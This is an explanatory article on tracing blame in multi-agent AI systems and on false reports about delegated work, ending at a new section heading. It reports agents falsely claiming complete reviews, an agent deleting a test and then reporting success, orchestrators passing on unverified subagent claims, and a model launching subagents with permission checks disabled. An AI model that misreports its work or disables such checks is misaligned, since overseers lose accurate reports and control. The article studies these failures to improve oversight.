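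Tracing where information came from doesn't show which agent introduced an error. Guo and colleagues describe a system that was asked which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but a later agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. The agent that misread the result and the agents that repeated its error all relied on earlier text, though only the first introduced the error.

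BLADE audits how each agent used what it received. It relies on Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options and gives a probability for each. For every step, Jev estimates which earlier step that step depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. BLADE then selects at most two likely sources per step and has Jev classify how the step used each one. The step may have used its source faithfully, passed on an existing error, repaired one, or introduced a new one, for instance by misreading the source or accepting an unverified claim as fact. Finally, BLADE gives Jev the whole log and these findings, and Jev picks the decisive step, which can be one the audit didn't flag.

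An audit like this would probably clear the accountant's reader, which copied its text faithfully, and might flag the orchestrator for accepting the checker's report without verifying it. The checker would be harder to catch, because its fault was leaving thirty pages unopened rather than misusing something it received.

Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and Who&When Pro. Across five groups of runs, its accuracy averaged 66.8 percent for agents and 57.6 percent for steps, compared with 60.3 and 52.0 percent when Jev read the whole log. Adding only the links between steps gave mixed results, while adding the audit findings improved step accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points in each of the four groups tested. Shuffling the findings among the steps removed most or all of the benefit, so the content of the audit matters, not just the longer prompt. BLADE's lead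 over other published methods is harder to interpret because the researchers rebuilt those methods around Jev and simplified some of them.

The table puts the main Who&When results together. Each cell gives agent accuracy and then step accuracy, in percent.

| Method | Magentic-One logs | Automatically assembled teams | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 / 4.2 | 29.1 / 19.1 | Liao and colleagues |
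| Whole log at once, GPT-4o | 48.3 / 5.2 | 59.5 / 15.9 | Liao and colleagues |
| AgenTracer | 63.8 / 20.7 | 63.7 / 37.3 | Liao and colleagues |
| Error-propagation model, GPT-4o | 74.1 / 32.8 | 66.7 / 50.0 | Liao and colleagues |
| Whole log at once, Jev | 50.0 / 24.1 | 64.3 / 50.0 | Guo and colleagues |
| BLADE, Jev | 58.6 / 31.0 | 66.7 / 54.0 | Guo and colleagues |
| Plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9 / 35.7 | 65.1 / 52.4 | Zheng and colleagues |
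| Plain prompt, Opus 5 | 82.1 / 35.7 | 66.7 / 50.8 | Zheng and colleagues |

A plain prompt to a 2026 model does about as well as an elaborate method built on an older model, although Zheng and colleagues used only part of the logs. The elaborate methods might still help newer models, but Liao and colleagues' method scored lower with three newer open-weight models than with GPT-4o.

### What happens inside the model

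Zheng and colleagues also asked whether a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) can indicate the right step even when the model names the wrong one. They studied seven small open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each layer of a model, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input. The probe scores every step in the log, and its answer is the step with the highest score.

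The probes found the right step more often than any of three prompting methods, for every model and on both kinds of log. With the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on logs from the automatically assembled teams, the probe scored 47.6 percent and the best prompt scored 14.3 percent. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

They then tried to close the gap by intervening in the model's attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. They looked for "locator" heads, which concentrate on the faulty step, and "writer" heads, which contribute most to the model's answer. When the model reads a new log, each locator head counts as a vote for the step it attends to most, and the researchers add a signal for the winning step to the writer heads. This "grafting" raised the Qwen model's score to 30.2 percent. It beat all three prompts on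 step accuracy in every comparison but sometimes lowered agent accuracy. On the Magentic-One logs, the same Qwen model named the right agent in 64.3 percent of cases with the best prompt and 32.1 percent with grafting.

The phrase "knows-but-won't-say" overstates the evidence. Unlike the prompted models, the probes were trained on labelled logs, so some of their advantage may come from regularities in Who&When's labels, such as the typical position or wording of a faulty step. A word-based classifier trained on the same logs would be a useful control. Grafting is somewhat better evidence because it uses the model's own attention to choose the step in a new log, but the researchers still needed labelled logs to decide which attention heads to use.

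Jin and colleagues found that a model's raw internal representation of the decisive step closely resembles its representation of the other steps. The two results are compatible because representations can be similar overall and still differ slightly in a way that a trained classifier learns to detect. Jin and colleagues' method, ReCast, exploits such differences. It improved on the strongest competing method by 9.2 points on the Magentic-One logs and by 5.7 on the others. None of this shows that the largest models have a similar gap. With a plain prompt, Opus 5 finds more of the faulty steps in the automatically assembled teams than the best of the small models' probes does.

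### Planted errors, surface cues and known answers

Magentic-One appears in both benchmarks, with natural failures in Who&When and planted ones in Who&When Pro. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the same judge reading the whole log found the right step in 24.1 percent of the natural failures and 78.7 percent of the planted ones. Length explains part of the difference, since many of the planted runs are short and accuracy drops to 52.6 percent on planted runs with more than seven agent steps. The experts' uncertain labels on the natural failures probably explain some more. Planted errors also seem more conspicuous. A step that BLADE's audit flags for introducing an error is the decisive one 59.5 percent of the time on the Magentic-One runs in Who&When Pro, compared with 11.9 percent in Who&When.

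Log files sometimes reveal where an error was planted. Magentic-One keeps a ledger of the orchestrator's instructions, and in 636 of the 811 runs with planted errors, the only ledger entry that doesn't match the log marks the error. A judge that read the original files could score well just by comparing the ledger with the log. Guo and colleagues removed the ledger before testing.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for this sort of shortcut systematically. One part of Who&When Pro contains 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. A simple classifier that used only the words of each step, without access to the task or the other steps, found the planted error in all 311. GPT-4.1 found 58.8 percent of the errors and Claude Sonnet 5 found 57.2 percent. A perfect score on these runs therefore doesn't require checking a step against what happened earlier.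 The classifier may have picked up traces left by the planting, or the errors may be so blatant that a careful reader could spot them from a single step. Xu and Gao's tests don't distinguish between these explanations.

ALFAgent's logs have a second flaw. In all but one run, the agent's written reasoning stops at the planted error, and the later steps have none. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these logs, and both scored between 99.7 and 100 percent. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, without moving the error itself, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9. A judge can therefore score almost perfectly on one agent's logs and still be almost useless on logs without the flaw. This is a particular risk for trained judges, including any that learn from planted faults.

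The mixture of failures can also decide which method looks better. AFTraj, another benchmark in the audit, has 108 planted and 55 natural failures:

| Method | All | Natural | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees one turn at a time | 50.3% | 20.0% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 54.5% | 63.9% |

The classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall, but an overseer dealing with natural failures would much prefer GPT-4.1. Task type partly confounds the comparison, because all of AFTraj's coding failures are planted and most of its natural failures come from a different kind of task. Even so, scores on planted errors are poor evidence of how well a judge will do on natural failures.

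Results also depend on the scoring rule. In a third benchmark, Aegis, the task is to identify every faulty agent in a conversation. On its usual measure, which gives partial credit, blaming every agent scores 49.2 percent and GPT-4.1 scores 50.0 percent. When Xu and Gao required exactly the right set of agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 percent. The stricter measure is more appropriate for an overseer who has to hold someone responsible, because the usual one barely penalizes a judge for accusing innocent agents.

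Benchmarks also differ in the information they give the judge. Who&When includes the correct answer to each task, and a judge that has it can compare it with the system's answer and work backwards to the error. Liao and colleagues and Guo and colleagues withhold the correct answer, since someone in the accountant's position wouldn't have it, and they leave out or adapt methods that depend on it. But their judges still start with the information that every run failed, while an overseer often has to find out whether a run failed. AFTraj is closer to the overseer's situation, because the judge sees the run one turn at a time and has to decide whether anything has gone wrong yet.

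### From attribution to repair

Engineers want a system that works, and a judge's agreement with the labels measures this only indirectly. A judge can identify the labeled step without finding a correction that the agents can carry out. It can also choose another step and still point to a good repair, because several changes may fix the same run.

DoVer, a method from Ma and colleagues, measures success by counting repairs rather than matches with labels. It divides a long log into separate attempts at the task. For each attempt, a model proposes what went wrong and writes a specific change to the suspect instruction or plan, such as a clearer instruction to a subagent. DoVer makes the change, reruns the system from that point, and checks whether it succeeds or at least gets further than before.

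DoVer turned 18 to 28 percent of failed attempts into successes when tested with Magentic-One on tasks from the same sources as Who&When. It also confirmed or refuted 30 to 60 percent of the proposed explanations. The rest stayed unsettled, which limits the method. If a subagent fails again after receiving a better instruction, the diagnosis may have been wrong, or the subagent may be unable to do the job. On mathematics problems with a different agent system, DoVer turned 49 percent of failures into successes. These results show that a tested diagnosis can produce a repair, but they don't show how much more often a correct attribution does so than an incorrect one. To measure that, researchers would have to apply equally careful corrections at the labelled step and at other steps, and rerun each version many times.

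AgenTracer passed its diagnoses back to existing multi-agent systems as feedback, and their performance improved by 4.8 to 14.2 percent. This is some indirect evidence that the diagnoses were accurate, though a second attempt with any sensible criticism might have helped as well.

Rerunning is also not always possible. A system that has sent an email or changed a live database can't simply return to an earlier step, and the original web pages may have changed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) nevertheless requires an actual rerun for claims about what caused a failure, and proposes a reporting standard based on this requirement. By that standard, most of the accuracy figures for outside judges measure how often the judge agrees with a label, without confirming that the label identifies the cause.

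It may be possible to repair a failure without identifying the agent responsible. *Dittany* (2026), a framework for repairing multi-agent systems, compares the results a task requires with those the agents have produced so far. If work already planned can still supply a missing result, it schedules that work or waits for it. Otherwise it changes the plan. In the accountant's case, such a system could detect that thirty rates lacked page comparisons and order them. This would work only if the task listed the comparisons as a requirement and the system didn't rely on the checker's claim to have made them.

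## Faults in the instruction, in the work, and in the use made of it

A delegated task can go wrong in the orchestrator's instruction, in the subagent's work, or in the orchestrator's use of the result. An overseer with a complete trace can tell these apart by comparing the instruction with the user's request, the result with the instruction, and the final answer with the result. In the accountant's case, leaving out the warning about poor scans was a fault in the instruction, and skipping thirty pages was a fault in the work. If the reader had returned the correct 1.5 percent and the orchestrator had billed 15 percent, the fault would have been in the use of the result.

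### The wrong question, answered correctly

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a faulty instruction. An orchestrator running OpenAI's GPT-5 had to find the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez that was published after GPT-5's training data ended. The orchestrator instead told a subagent to find the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The subagent correctly answered 2015, so its transcript contains no mistake, but the user got the wrong year.

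The user's wording may have contributed, since the study's sample prompt asks for the release year of "each of the following" and lists titles, apparently without mentioning books. But the orchestrator gave the subagent a guess as if it were a fact, when it could have passed on the bare title or said it was unsure what kind of work it referred to.

The study compared four arrangements: a model without tools, a single agent with web search, an orchestrator that had to delegate every question, and an orchestrator that could also answer from memory. The orchestrators could search the web only through their subagents, which sent back just a final answer. Four models from 2025 answered questions about the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, economic growth rates and the launch years of products. Some facts dated from before the models' training data ended and some from after.

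Single agents did about equally well on old and new facts, with average accuracy of 77 and 75 percent. Agents forced to delegate matched them on old facts but fell to 66 percent on new ones, and agents that could choose whether to delegate fell from 74 percent on old facts to 64 percent on new ones.

Stojanovska and colleagues measured how often orchestrators altered the task by having another model compare each instruction about a book with the user's request. When GPT-5 had to delegate, it added the type of work (such as a book, film or song) to as many as 98 percent of its instructions about older books, and 93 percent of those additions were right. For the 2026 books, only 6 percent of these additions were right. A wrong addition did not always lead to a wrong answer. GPT-5 still got 60 percent of the 2026 books right with forced delegation, compared with 91 percent when it searched by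 itself.

A single agent also makes bad guesses, but it sees the search results and can correct them. Banning the orchestrator from adding details would also do some harm. In one run, it correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right book.

### Missing information and wrong order

An instruction can also leave out something essential or arrive too early. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 300 tasks set in a simulated company with eleven agents in six departments. Each agent can use only the tools for its own role, so agents have to delegate to one another. No agent is the permanent orchestrator; whichever agent receives the task starts the delegation, and the others can delegate further.

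Some agents never made a required handoff, and others made one without the necessary information. In one run, an agent delegated work on a help article without including the article's text. The recipient asked for it, but the first agent's process ended without a reply. In another, an agent asked a tester to edit a file on a branch (a separate working copy of the code) that did not exist yet. The agent created the branch later but never repeated the request. A developer agent created a checklist file that the tester was supposed to create, then delegated the task to the tester anyway. The tester failed because the file already existed.

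Faults like these can make a competent agent look bad. The agent that maintains help articles passed 64.4 percent of the time when it started the chain, but only 34.4 percent when the human resources agent did. The two groups contain different tasks, so upstream faults may not explain the whole gap. But Yu and colleagues found that when this agent came later in the chain, failures often began before it acted.

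### Bad work and misused results

In another of the company's tasks, an agent running GPT-5.4 had to put a meeting on "Alice's primary calendar". It used Alice's email address as the calendar's name, and the software returned an error because no such calendar existed. The instruction didn't include the exact name, "alice-primary", so the first attempt is partly excusable. But the agent then ignored the error, carried on with the rest of the task and left the meeting out of its final summary.

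Misuse of a sound result is easiest to see when an orchestrator rejects a correct answer. In *Lost in Delegation*, a subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator gave the year as 2022 in its recorded reasoning and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators challenged only about 0.3 percent of correct answers. Much more often, they delegated the task again, which they did after 6.4 percent of correct answers about old facts and 8.8 percent about new ones. Asking again usually wastes effort without making the answer wrong.

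### Judging each agent by its own inputs

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for separating an agent's own errors from those it inherits. The paper applies the method to three open-source "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes and an orchestrator produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

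The method takes one sentence that an agent wrote, along with everything the agent received from others. It assumes that this material is true and that its citations are correct. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then carries out five steps:

1. It finds all the passages in the agent's inputs that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a **hallucination**.
2. It works out which citations belong to each passage.
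3. It removes the passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is **uncited input reliance**.
4. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is an **uncited output**.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these don't support it, the error is **insufficient citations**. Otherwise the sentence passes.

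Like BLADE's audit, this test would clear the accountant's reader. It would also catch the checker. The checker claimed to have compared all forty rates, but its inputs included only ten pages, so the claim would fail at the first step. The test would miss the orchestrator's silence about the scans because it examines what agents report, not what they ask for. For the same reason, it might find nothing wrong with the answer about *The Night We Met*.

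To validate the method, two people labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled any disagreements. The first two people's labels agreed with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.71. The method gave the same label as the people in 76 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.62, and found the same supporting passages in 75 percent. With only 50 sentences, the true match rate could plausibly be from about 63 to 86 percent. An error rate of roughly one in four is tolerable for comparing agents over hundreds of sentences, but too high for blaming an agent for a single sentence.

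### Why the weakest agent caused fewer of the errors

Hirsch and colleagues measured each agent in two ways, using 20 research questions. They first sampled sentences from everything the agent wrote and counted how many had errors. Then they traced each faulty sentence in the final reports back to the agent that introduced the error.

| System | Agent | Sampled sentences with errors | Share of final-report errors that began there |
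|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | none |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | none |

AI-Q's researcher made errors more than twice as often as its orchestrator, but the orchestrator introduced most of the errors in the final reports. Out of every 100 sentences in those reports that needed a citation, about 41 lacked adequate support. Based on the share of errors traced to each agent, roughly 35 of those began with the orchestrator and 6 with the researcher. The orchestrator writes the final report, so its errors go straight to the reader. A researcher's error reaches the reader only if the orchestrator uses that part of the notes, and it often doesn't.

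The order of the search also affects the result, because the method tests the orchestrator first and looks further back only if the orchestrator passes. Suppose a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator repeats it but drops the citation. The method attributes the error to the orchestrator and never checks the researcher. The search also ends if the test wrongly finds the orchestrator at fault, so 84.7 percent may overstate the orchestrator's share. The earliest-decisive-error rule has the opposite bias, towards blaming agents that acted early.

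The traced share shows which errors reach readers now, and the sampled rate shows which agent's work is unreliable. Hirsch and colleagues used each to design a repair to AI-Q. One replaced the researcher's notes, which were very unreliable, with the original extracts from the web pages it cited. Only 3.8 percent of those extracts had errors. The other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, because most errors in the final reports involved citations.

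They tested the changes separately on 50 questions. Citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support, rose from 64.5 percent to 69.7 with the extracts and 69.6 with the instruction. Citation precision, which measures whether the citations are relevant, rose from 87.6 percent to 94.1 with the extracts and 91.0 with the instruction. Report quality barely changed. The recall scores have standard errors of three to four points, so the five-point gains are promising but not conclusive. With the new instruction, the orchestrator's share of the remaining errors fell to 77.0 percent and the researcher's rose to 23.0.

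Blame for a particular false sentence depends on that sentence's history, which an average can't show. The type of error also matters. About 70 percent of the errors that began with AI-Q's orchestrator concerned citations, and a missing citation is usually less serious than an invented fact. In MS-Agent, nearly all of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors, and some reports cited internal note numbers that meant nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit was much worse, because 95 percent of its final-report errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

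Some of the blame may belong to the people who chose the models. AI-Q's orchestrator ran GPT-5.2, while its researcher ran a small 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model. TrajectoryKit used a 20-billion-parameter model for every role. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that these choices explain much of the pattern, but they didn't test this by running the same system with different models.

### When a subagent should question its instruction

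Judging an agent's work against the inputs it received protects the agent from blame for other agents' mistakes. If applied too strictly, this standard would also excuse a subagent that ignored an obvious problem with its instruction.

In another run from *Lost in Delegation*, GPT-5 had to find the release year of *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The orchestrator asked for the year of "the most notable film or short film" with that title. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator passed that on to the user. The instruction was wrong, but the subagent was also at fault, because it had no good evidence for 1913 and clear evidence that the orchestrator might be looking for a book. A fairer rule would hold a subagent responsible for reporting any gap or contradiction that its inputs reveal.

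In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue for a duty of this kind. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on human organisations, meaning the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking about them. If every agent in a long chain has a wide zone, a misunderstanding at the top can pass down the whole chain. They want agents to challenge an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it, but they warn that training to follow instructions may make models reluctant to do so. They propose this framework but don't test it.

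It is only fair to expect a subagent to question its instructions if it has someone to ask. The agent that requested the missing article text did what it should have, and the blame for that failure belongs to the agent that sent the incomplete instruction. Too many questions would also slow the work down. *AgentAsk* (2025) tries to limit them with a small module that asks targeted questions at handoffs, though it can't fix errors that arise within an agent.

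*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends handing work over on a form with fixed fields. In its example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from the head office. If the chatbot had used a form, blank fields for departure airport and cabin class would have prompted the booking agent to ask. A form makes missing information obvious, but it would not have helped with *The Night We Met*, because the orchestrator would have filled in "song".

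Telling subagents to report problems has mixed results. When a website blocked access during the search experiments, single agents answered 73 percent of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54 percent under forced delegation and 52 percent under optional delegation. One reason may be that orchestrators didn't always learn that a page had been blocked, and some kept sending subagents back to it. Stojanovska and colleagues then instructed subagents to report blocked pages. Under forced delegation, accuracy on questions about economic growth rose from 35 to 44 percent for GPT-5 but fell from 73 to 64 percent for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

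### When an orchestrator should check a result

An orchestrator has a stronger duty to check, because it chose to delegate and its answer goes to the user. In one AI-Q run, a researcher subagent invented a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud service, including commands that don't appear in Google's documentation, and cited a real page from it. The orchestrator turned the procedure into a vaguer recommendation and kept the citation. By the input-based test, the orchestrator did nothing wrong, but a human editor who published the claim without opening the page would normally share the blame.

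Unchecked results cause many failures in newer models too. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 166 office tasks, with and without subagents. In 124 cases, a model succeeded alone but failed when it could delegate. Over half of these failures happened because a failed, corrupted or unverified result passed along the chain, including 14 of the 22 failures by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. This category combines the subagent's bad work with the orchestrator's failure to catch it, so it doesn't show how to divide the blame between them.

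Checking can rescue a task, but it can also waste money. Of the 20 tasks that Qwen3.8-Max completed only when it could delegate, Ding and colleagues credit seven to subagents that verified work and fixed errors. In 349 cases across the eight models, the model succeeded with or without delegation, but delegating cost more and saved no steps. The main cause was unnecessary work such as redundant checks, repeated operations and detours. An orchestrator can also do harm if it checks work against a faulty memory, as one did with *A Gathering of Shadows*.

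It is therefore reasonable to expect the orchestrator to check subagents' work against evidence, and to check more carefully when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. The orchestrator doesn't always have to redo the work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A should monitor how well B supervises C.

The accountant's case shows how much less work this can take. One of the forty rates was wrong, and the checker had skipped thirty pages. If the orchestrator had chosen three rates at random and compared them with the page images itself, it would have had a 7.5 percent chance of finding the wrong one. If it had instead looked in the checker's log to see whether the checker had opened the pages for those three rates, it would have had a 99 percent chance of finding at least one skipped page. It would have needed access to the log, not just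 the checker's report.

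## False reports about delegated work

In the accountant's case, nothing in the orchestrator's context contradicted the checker's false report, so the orchestrator told the accountant that all forty rates matched the pages. This is misreported delegation, a false or misleading account of what was delegated, what a subagent did, or what was checked. It hides the failure from the overseer and makes the evidence about which agent was responsible unreliable.

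### Forms of misreported delegation

An orchestrator can misreport delegated work in at least four ways:

- It can describe a delegation or a review that never happened, for example by telling the accountant that a second reader confirmed the rates when it never started one.
- It can pass on a subagent's claim as if someone had verified it. "All forty rates match the pages" sounds like a finding, but the orchestrator knows only that the checker wrote it.
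- It can leave out that a subagent failed or did only part of the job. Suppose the checker had admitted that it skipped thirty pages, and the orchestrator dropped that sentence from its summary.
- It can present a subagent's work as its own. The client's bill stays the same, but an overseer may then credit or repair the wrong agent.

Subagents can mislead the orchestrator in the same ways, as the checker did.

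A misreported delegation differs from a factual hallucination because it concerns the system's own actions, so an overseer can compare it with the trace. If a model gives the wrong release year for a novel, the overseer needs a source outside the run to catch the mistake. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction.

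Lying is also different, because a liar believes that a statement is false and makes it to deceive. The accountant's orchestrator passed on a falsehood without lying. The checker is harder to judge, because its own transcript showed that it had opened only ten pages, but a model can lose track of what it has done during a long run.

Occasionally the trace contains better evidence of what an agent knew. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to convert a set of software tests. It deleted one that it couldn't convert and mentioned the removal in its written reasoning, but then wrote "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick in its report to the user. The agent evidently had the correct information when it wrote the report, though the transcript doesn't prove that it meant to mislead anyone. Most researchers avoid the question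 of intent and check only whether the report matches the record.

### How OverclaimBench works

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of tests for whether agents overclaim. They define overclaiming as asserting, in the final response, an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. The quality of the work doesn't matter, so an agent that reads only half the files but says so is not overclaiming.

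In each of the five scenarios, an agent's task is to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. Each collection contains one to four planted defects.

| Scenario | Files to review | One of the planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | the service stores and returns full payment-card numbers |
| Review of a company's computing infrastructure | 100 | a fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
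| Release check for a payments service | 221 | a batch request that checks permission for the first account only |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | an incorrect step |
| Planning a software team's next round of work | 519 | a backup job that reports success while failing |

All the tasks are feasible. Every collection fits in each commercial model's context window, and the largest fills 76 percent of the smallest window. The prompts don't pressure the agents to cheat, and they include a request for each agent to explain how it scoped its review.

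Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models. The eight commercial models ran in their makers' own coding tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

A program then worked out which files each system had read. It counted a file as touched if the results of a tool call included at least one line that appeared in no other file, which is a generous standard. The researchers added the subagents' session records to the run, so a file counted as touched if any agent in the team had touched it.

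A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, received the final response, any saved report and the list of untouched files. It sorted the incomplete reviews into three groups: those that admitted a gap, those that didn't mention it, and those that explicitly claimed a full review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading.

### What the agents did and what they reported

At least one file went untouched in 67.9 percent of the runs. Of the reports on these 774 incomplete reviews, 52.8 percent explicitly claimed that the review was complete and 27.5 percent did not mention the gap, so 80.4 percent were misleading. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Opus 5 made 36 false claims of completeness in 100 runs but never just omitted the gap, while Grok 4.6 made only 8 false claims and omitted the gap in another 54 runs.

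An overseer doesn't know in advance which reviews are incomplete. Across the experiment, 988 reviews disclosed no gap, but 622 of them (63 percent) had one.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. In 17.8 percent of the runs where an agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines.

### Requiring and forbidding subagents

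In the main experiment, agents could choose to delegate. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of its 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44, while Opus 5 and the GPT and Gemini models never did. When Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 left a review incomplete, they falsely claimed to have finished it in 56 percent of the delegated runs and 74 percent of the others. They delegated more often in some scenarios than in others, so the comparison doesn't show that delegation made the reports more honest.

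Smyth and colleagues therefore ran another 1,200 reviews with six models. In half the prompts, they told the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the work, and in the other half, they told it to do everything itself. All the agents complied.

Delegation improved the work. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9 to 97.3 percent, and the share of lines read from 67.0 to 87.3 percent. The share of planted defects reported in the reviews rose from 49.9 to 69.6 percent.

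Most of the models got worse at reporting gaps. The table gives the number of misleading reviews out of all incomplete ones. Each model had 100 runs in each condition.

| Model | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 of 74 (61%) | 48 of 57 (84%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21 of 28 (75%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 of 57 (65%) | 22 of 22 (100%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 58 of 61 (95%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
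| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70 of 75 (93%) | 64 of 64 (100%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45 of 47 (96%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| All six | 276 of 342 (81%) | 183 of 195 (94%) |

The increase across the three Claude models is too large to attribute to chance, although Opus 5 had only six incomplete delegated reviews. The GPT models were misleading about nearly every incomplete review in both conditions.

Despite these percentages, delegation made the system more trustworthy in one sense. Misleading reviews fell from 46 percent of all runs to 31 percent, because delegation left far fewer gaps to hide. Sonnet 5 was the only model that produced more misleading reviews when it delegated. The number of reviews that admitted a gap fell more sharply, from 66 when the agent worked alone to 12 when it delegated.

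One possible reason is that the orchestrator knew about the gap and left it out of its report. A subagent may instead have skipped files and reported that it had finished, in which case the orchestrator repeated a claim that nothing in its context contradicted. Or the orchestrator may never have assigned some of the files to anyone. The mix of scenarios may also have changed, which would affect the published rates because they pool all five scenarios and agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review than in the others.

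OverclaimBench can't separate these explanations. Its definition refers to evidence in the agent's own context, but its measurements combine what all the agents read, and the judge never sees the messages between agents. It can therefore show that a system's report is false, but not which agent made it false. The researchers could find out by checking in their existing records whether each subagent told the orchestrator about the gap in its work.

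### Missed defects and the limits of the benchmark

Agents that falsely claimed their reviews were complete also missed more defects. In the main experiment, they missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, compared with 42.0 percent for agents that left a gap without mentioning it and 32.4 percent for agents that touched every file.

Agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete had the highest rate of missed defects, 76.8 percent, so the false claim doesn't cause the misses. Agents miss defects mainly because they haven't read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2 percent of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, and 1.8 percent of the others. The false claim matters because a user who believes the review is complete may approve the release instead of asking for the unread files to be reviewed.

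Counting the files an agent opened will not catch every false report, because an agent can read everything and still report falsely on it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked it to sign off on the proof. In several runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, found nothing wrong, and said it had checked the argument line by line.

The researchers warn against applying their rates to agent work in general. They used only five scenarios and refined them mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They also made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But the true rates could be higher if models behave better when they suspect a test. The researchers keep the files private to prevent future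 models from training on them, so other groups need permission to repeat the exact tests.

### When an orchestrator repeats what a subagent told it

Internal reports and preliminary measurements suggest that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", according to a review included in Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (July 2026). Another model, Claude Mythos 5, reviewed the card's alignment chapter. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked it whether a draft of the chapter left out anything important. Mythos 5 replied that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents.

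Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to analyse multi-agent settings in future. This is good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but the card gives no rate for it. Mythos 5 could also use subagents for the review, so an overseer would want to know which of its findings Mythos 5 had checked.

The same card reports that Opus 5 had improved substantially at disclosing its own bad or lazy behaviour. But an orchestrator that describes its own work honestly can still pass on false claims, because it may not know what its subagents skipped.

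There is little evidence so far of how later models compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports in its summary that the new model is less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim it has completed a task. The summary doesn't mention relayed claims, but it does report that in very rare cases the model launched subagents with permission checks disabled. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for the older Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that the model coped well with wrong conclusions from subagents. That is useful, but it differs from telling the user which conclusions nobody has checked.

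An orchestrator can also change a subagent's claim when reporting it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a programmer whose application played no sound. A subagent suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio, but the orchestrator's final report stated as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data". Later tests got sound working by bypassing a larger part of the system, so they didn't show whether that component was at fault. The subagent had been right to express doubt, and the orchestrator left that doubt out. An overseer who read only the report would have blamed the subagent for the orchestrator's overconfidence.

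### False reports in ordinary work

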